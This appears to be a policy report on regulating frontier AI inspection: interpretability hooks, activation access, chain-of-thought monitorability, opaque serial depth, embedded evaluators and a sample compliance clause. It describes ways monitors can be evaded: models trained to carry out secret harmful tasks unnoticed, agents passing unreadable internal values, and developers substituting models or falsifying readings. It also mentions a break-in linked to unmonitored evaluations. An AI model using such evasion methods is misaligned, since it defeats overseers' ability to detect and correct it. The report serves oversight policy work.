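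On 3 December 2026 the leading closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 337, which a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The research group Epoch AI uses a different index and puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months. The true gap may be larger, because developers may have reached these scores earlier with private models.

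If a hook requirement covered only the leading closed developers, an uncovered company could offer similar capabilities about three months later. The leaders would probably have built better models by then, so the rule would still apply to the most capable models. But three months is little time to learn from inspections and persuade other countries to adopt the same rule.

Developers would also worry about losing their lead. In the hypothetical 90-day training run, efficient hooks would add about three days and ordinary PyTorch hooks would add 42. If the release slipped by the same amount and the competitor wasn't delayed, efficient hooks would use up about 3% of a 93-day lead and ordinary ones almost half. A government that wanted its companies to stay ahead might accept the three-day delay but would almost certainly reject the 42-day one.

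An open model that the rule did not cover would at least be easy to inspect after its release. Krywko (2026) explains in *China's Kimi K3 and the rise of open-weight AI models* that publishing the weights lets other organisations run and modify the model themselves. A European inspector could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, attach hooks and read its activations without asking Moonshot or the Chinese government. The inspector would still lack the training records and earlier checkpoints. If the inspection revealed a hidden dangerous behaviour, the EU could stop companies from offering the model in Europe, but nobody could recall copies already downloaded.

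## Should the law prescribe hooks, or only what an inspector must be able to learn?

An inspector can attach hooks to an open model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, although no law required its developer to install any. A law could therefore require developers to let inspectors read the values a model computes internally, and let engineers decide how to provide that access. Some researchers think this would not be enough, because an inspector may be unable to understand a model that nobody designed for inspection.

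### Designing models for inspection

Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025), in *Interpretability as Alignment*, want developers to treat interpretability as a design constraint from the start. They ask for:

- separate modules that an auditor can examine one at a time;
- sparse activity, so that few units matter for any one calculation;
- a limit on how many unrelated meanings a unit may carry;
- audit hooks that keep unalterable records of the model's state;
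- a structure that lets engineers edit one part precisely;
- a record of where each internal representation came from.

Besides copying out numbers, their audit hooks would log each decision and the circuit, or group of components, that produced it. An auditor could then check, for example, whether a circuit that detects bias becomes active for every demographic group.

Sengupta and colleagues mainly have private oversight in mind. Certification bodies could repeat standard tests on each new version of a model, insurers could price the risk of failure, and corporate buyers could write traceability into their contracts. They mention government mandates as one way to give developers a financial reason to cooperate.

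They also acknowledge that these constraints may reduce a model's raw capability, and that current methods need a lot of expert labour and don't yet scale to frontier models. They warn of "explanation theater", in which auditors accept a convincing story about a model that would fail under scrutiny. A law requiring circuit-level logs today would encourage this, because developers would have to submit explanations that nobody can reliably check. There is a stronger case for planning ahead with simple hooks, which are easier to build into a new training system than to add to an old one.

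### Why Anthropic's chief executive opposed a mandate

Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, is one of the best-known advocates of interpretability research, but his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* argued against requiring companies to use it. He wrote that the field was so young that it was "not even clear what a prospective law should ask companies to do". He preferred a law requiring companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they used interpretability to test models before release.

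A contributor to the EU's Code of Practice took a similar view that year in an online discussion of the third draft, writing that the Code was supposed to specify outcomes and that interpretability techniques were not yet good enough to prescribe. The final Code provides for evaluators to have access to activations where appropriate, but it doesn't specify how to use them.

By June 2026 Amodei wanted much stronger regulation. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed compulsory outside testing for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model that failed. But he still did not ask for an interpretability rule, and a footnote explains why he distrusts fixed lists of requirements. Anthropic had found with its own voluntary policies that requirements of little value could take up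 95% of the compliance effort, while those policies missed some of the biggest risks. Laws are also slower to change than a company's own policies.

The framework that Anthropic (2026) published with the essay doesn't mention hooks or activations either. Independent evaluators would receive the developer's unredacted risk report, access to its most capable models and reasonable answers to their questions. The framework could still lead to hooks indirectly, because a government agency could seek a ban on further releases if an evaluator lacked "sufficient time and/or access to conduct a high-integrity evaluation". If a good evaluation came to depend on activations, a developer that refused to provide them would risk such a ban.

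Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, proposes legislation that includes embedded evaluators with employee-like access, according to Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). At a company whose researchers read activations, that access ought to include those readings. Amodei therefore supports deeper inspection than he did in 2025, but there is no sign that he wants the law to choose the method. He has an obvious interest in flexible rules, though Anthropic has a large interpretability team and could probably comply with a hook requirement more easily than most of its rivals.

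### When does each kind of standard work?

The regulatory scholars Cary Coglianese and David Lazer compared three kinds of rule in a 2003 article:

- A design standard suits an industry whose firms are so alike that one good method works for nearly all of them.
- A performance standard suits a result that the regulator can measure easily.
- Management-based regulation suits an industry whose firms differ and whose results are hard to measure. Each firm must study its own risks, write a plan and keep records that inspectors can check.

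American seafood safety rules belong to the last group. A processor must work out where contamination could occur, monitor those points and record the results. California's SB 53 is similar because each developer writes its own safety framework.

Frontier developers use different architectures and change them often, which counts against prescribing a particular hook. A regulator also can't require an honest model, because no probe measures honesty reliably enough. Access to the values a model computes internally is much easier to test. An inspector can ask for the output of layer 40 on a certain prompt and check whether the developer supplies the correct numbers by the deadline. A performance standard could therefore work now for access, though not for safety.

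A design standard would still be useful for the format of the readings. Since 1996, new cars in America have had a standard 16-pin diagnostic socket, so a mechanic can plug the same scanner into any of them. A standard file format for activations would similarly save inspectors from learning a new system at every company, and it would barely restrict how developers build models.

Coglianese later warned that firms may design their products to pass a test without achieving the result the regulator wanted, as Volkswagen did. An access test should therefore let the inspector choose the prompts and layers without telling the firm in advance.

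### The price of readable reasoning

Researchers and developers are having a similar argument about how to keep chains of thought readable. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak and colleagues, including staff from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, called the ability to monitor this text fragile and asked developers to consider how their choices would affect it. A company could lose that ability by building a model that reasons in what researchers call "neuralese", lists of numbers instead of words. Inspectors would then depend much more on hooks.

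The industry has so far offered cautious norms. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, which represents leading developers, recommends architectures that need written reasoning to solve long problems, until interpretability offers similar insight. It also advises against training the reasoning to "look nice". Both recommendations apply only "all else equal", so a company can set them aside if it sees good enough reason. The Forum does not recommend publishing chains of thought, because public attention might push developers to clean them up.

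How firm the rules need to be depends on what readable reasoning costs. In *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Delaney, Guest and Araujo call this cost, weighed against the benefit to society, the "monitorability tax". Suppose two companies each spend $1 billion a year running their models, and each could save $200 million by switching to neuralese, which people can't read, whatever the other did. If the saving were only $2 million, a voluntary agreement to keep reasoning readable might hold. At $200 million, the companies would probably need a law, and an international agreement if their rivals were abroad.

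OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* reports that a developer can often replace a model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons for longer. The smaller model can match the larger one's ability and is easier to monitor, but it uses more computing power overall.

Delaney and colleagues recommend some steps that make sense however large the tax turns out to be. Developers would publish the results of monitorability tests, and governments would start building the means to verify compliance before they needed it. Outside researchers would look for ways to monitor the next generation of architectures in case the present ones disappear. Research on hooks would serve this last purpose.

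### Opaque serial depth

Regulators could also ask how much reasoning a model's design allows it to do without writing it out. Google DeepMind's measure of this, opaque serial depth, is the length of the longest chain of calculations a model can perform without passing through text that people can read.

Take an ordinary language model with 100 layers. Each token passes through the layers once. The model can also draw on its earlier calculations, but whenever it does so the information moves up at least one layer. No silent chain can therefore be longer than 100 layers, however long the text. To reason further, the model must write a token and read it back. Now suppose a new design feeds the output of the last layer straight back into the first, 1,000 times, before it writes anything. Its silent chain can be 100 × 1,000 = 100,000 layers long. (The full measure counts the smaller steps inside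 each layer as well.)

Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) would have companies regularly report this figure and outsiders check it. The reports would cover every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public model of six months earlier, including internal prototypes. A company could report its model's depth relative to that of an open-weight model, such as "1.3 times", which would reveal little about the model's design. Redwood Research thinks the outside checkers might not need to see the design, because interviewing employees and giving them a way to report false figures to the checkers could be enough.

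Depth has two weaknesses as a legal measure. Agents could pass each other stored internal values instead of messages, which would barely increase the depth but could let them communicate in a form that people can't read. Depth also shows only what a design permits, so a model with a depth of 100,000 might still write out all its important reasoning.

Redwood Research therefore wants companies to run stress tests too. In one version, testers give a model an ordinary task and a secret, harmful one, and train it to complete the harmful task without alerting a monitor that reads its reasoning. The easier this is, the less monitorable the model is. Outside experts would see the unredacted results and run their own tests, perhaps every six months.

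### Should a rule cover the design or the outcome?

Safety researchers disagree about whether a commitment should cover hooks or what an inspector must be able to learn. In the forum discussion *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese*, the opening post proposes a rule based on outcomes. Companies would use a model internally only if it couldn't complete sophisticated sabotage tasks without a monitor catching it, even after testers had trained it to try. The monitor could use any interpretability method the company uses in practice. A company that failed could improve its monitor or undo whatever had made the model harder to read, so the rule wouldn't favour text over hooks.

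A reply in the same discussion argues that a rule against neuralese designs would be better. By the time a company can run the sabotage tests, it has already paid for the training and badly wants to use the model. Its staff would argue over every doubtful result and probably decide in favour of release. The tests also cover only the few kinds of misbehaviour that somebody thought to include. A new design might make little difference at first, then improve silent reasoning faster with each generation, so clear evidence would arrive only after the company had committed to the design.

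The outcome-based rule also depends on knowing which runs contained sabotage. According to *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, researchers often have to decide this by rules of thumb, which produce labelling errors. Suppose a monitor catches 95 of 100 real cases, but the testers wrongly label ten innocent runs as sabotage. If the monitor correctly doesn't flag those ten, its measured success rate falls from 95% to 86%, and it would fail a legal requirement of 90% that it actually meets.

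Another participant points out that silent serial depth has a precise mathematical definition, so a ban could be written around it. That is an advantage over vaguer terms such as "neuralese". However, a ban on deep designs would also rule out a deep model that somebody had learned to inspect well. A cautious legislature could instead use depth as a trigger. If a model had more than, say, ten times the depth of a named open model, the company would have to prove that inspectors could read the model's internal state before using it.

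The reply that prefers a design rule also suggests a compromise where companies publish the results of monitorability tests without having to reach a set score. Companies would have less reason to argue over the method, and they could include experimental tests too unreliable to use as pass-or-fail requirements.

### What disclosure can and cannot do

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, a paper from the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, proposes four figures for developers to publish. Two measure whether the reasoning text reads naturally and whether it faithfully reflects how the model reached its answer. The other two measure how much misbehaviour a monitor detects and how much better it does when it can read the reasoning. The paper also proposes that developers let outsiders examine chains of thought. None of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publishes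 all four figures, but each figure has been reported by at least one frontier developer, so developers could almost certainly comply with a law that required the full set.

Disclosure places little burden on developers, but the developer runs the tests and writes the report. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei acknowledged that with Anthropic's own reports, which run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). He was explaining why outsiders should work inside the companies.

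### Evaluators inside the companies

Developers already do a lot of monitoring voluntarily. METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) notes that AI companies use AI models to watch other models during training, evaluation and deployment. But a company can have a monitor and not run it. According to *Do AI models want to be monitored?*, no chain-of-thought monitors were running on the evaluations that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

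METR reported in October 2026, in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, that OpenAI's reinforcement learning runs also lacked monitoring when outside testers arrived that summer. OpenAI now monitors every such run for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. No law required this change or prevents OpenAI from reversing it. Someone working inside the company could notice a reversal within days.

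The leading companies promised in September 2026 to admit embedded evaluators. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the commitment as employee-like access to training, evaluation and deployment. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, wants the evaluators to try to verify or disprove each of a developer's safety claims. A claim such as "our monitor reads every reinforcement learning run" is much easier to check than a general assurance that a model is safe.

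GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends starting with how companies monitor their internal agents, what those agents have permission to do, and whether the models are aligned. The work would be continuous, whereas METR's investigators had only six days. It would include detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear procedure for raising urgent concerns.

These evaluators would need protection from the companies they assess. More than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter asking that evaluators have full editorial control and that their payment not depend on their findings. No AI company should own or govern an evaluation organisation, and each company should admit several such organisations so that readers can see where their findings differ. Independence from the companies may not satisfy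 everyone. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for their close ties to the effective altruism movement, which has long funded work on AI risk.

Hungary wants governments to take over this role. Its science and technology minister, Zoltán Tanács, argued on 1 December that voluntary promises were not enough (Bede, 2026, *Tanács Zoltán*). Hungary proposed a Frontier AI Safety Team of EU experts in an informal paper published in October. The team would join development and testing, assess risks, and slow or stop work on a model it considered dangerous. Power to stop a training run would make hooks far more useful, since a warning during training matters only if somebody can act on it. But most frontier training takes place outside the EU, where the team would need the developer's cooperation.

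### Five options compared

The costs in this table are for the imaginary 90-day training run, whose chips cost $216 million. The figure for evaluators assumes a team of five at $400,000 each.

| Option | Cost | Evidence gained | How easily an outsider can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribed hooks that run throughout training | About $8 million for efficient hooks, $101 million for ordinary ones | Live warnings, and readings from steps whose weights nobody saved | Hard, because the developer can turn hooks off or falsify readings |
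| Inspection on request | About $12 of chip time for 10,000 prompts, plus engineers' work | Activations from an existing model, on prompts the inspector chooses | Fairly easy, because the inspector can repeat the calculation |
| Checkpoints and training transcripts | About $39,000 for storage drives, and $216,000 for every 1,000 steps an inspector repeats | How a behaviour developed during training | Possible by sampling, though small falsifications may escape |
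| Disclosure | Mostly staff time | The results of tests the developer ran | Hard without further access |
| Embedded evaluators | About $2 million a year, plus security | Daily practice, including whether monitors are on | Depends on the evaluators' independence and freedom to publish |

The $12 estimate is based on prompts of 500 tokens. Even if hooks doubled the computing time, the computing would cost only about $24. The main expense would be paying engineers to prepare a version of the model that the inspectors can use.

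Prescribed hooks produce the least evidence for the burden they impose, but only they can give a warning during training. A legislature could limit them to that purpose, for example by requiring a live monitor on reinforcement learning runs and letting the developer decide whether it reads text, activations or both. Inspection on request and saved checkpoints would give an investigator most of what they need afterwards. Embedded evaluators could use both, and would know which questions to ask. Disclosure adds the least by itself, but it's the easiest to enact and gives the evaluators claims to test.

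### A sample clause

A duty to be inspectable on request might read like this:

1. A developer must enable an inspector to obtain the activations after any layer of any covered model the developer holds, for any input the inspector chooses, within five working days of a written request.
2. The developer may choose the method. The method must not change the model's weights, or change its activations by more than the published tolerance.
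3. Before it first uses a model, inside or outside the company, the developer must give the regulator a hash of the model's weights.
4. The developer may require the inspector to examine raw activations on its premises.
5. The developer may ask a court to review a request, and must preserve the model until the court decides.

The regulator could test compliance once a year without suspecting anything:

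1. The inspector picks three layers at random and sends 200 new prompts of about 500 tokens each.
2. The developer produces the activations, about 10 gigabytes in all, by the deadline.
3. The inspector hashes the weights on site and compares the result with the hash on file.
4. On a machine that both sides trust, the inspector uses those weights to recalculate the activations for 20 of the prompts, chosen at random. If *a* is the developer's reading and *a′* the inspector's, the developer passes when ‖*a* − *a′*‖ / ‖*a*‖ stays below the published tolerance for rounding differences.
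5. The inspector sends some of the prompts to the commercial service from an anonymous account and compares its answers with those of the inspected model.

If the developer had falsified the readings for 20 of the 200 prompts, the recalculation would have about an 89% chance of catching it.

A developer could still pass this test by presenting only its best-behaved model for inspection, since commercial services often send different requests to different models. The anonymous prompts would expose a crude substitution but might miss a subtler one, because answers vary between attempts and filters or hidden instructions can change them. The regulator would need a list of every model behind the service and a hash for each.

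The word "layer" would be ambiguous for the looping design described earlier. If a model runs its 100 layers 1,000 times before it writes a token, a developer could hand over only the readings from the last round and argue that it had supplied the activations after every layer. The inspector would miss 99.9% of the silent reasoning. The clause should cover every run of every layer, and any internal values that one agent passes to another.

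An inspector without a good probe could also receive perfect readings and learn nothing from them. The clause can't solve that problem, but it lets the inspector come back with a better probe next year, if the model still exists. It would have covered the encrypted model that METR's investigators could not query, because OpenAI still held it, but not a model that OpenAI had deleted. The legislature would therefore need to add a sixth paragraph requiring developers to keep each covered model, and the software to run it, in working order for several years after the model's last use.
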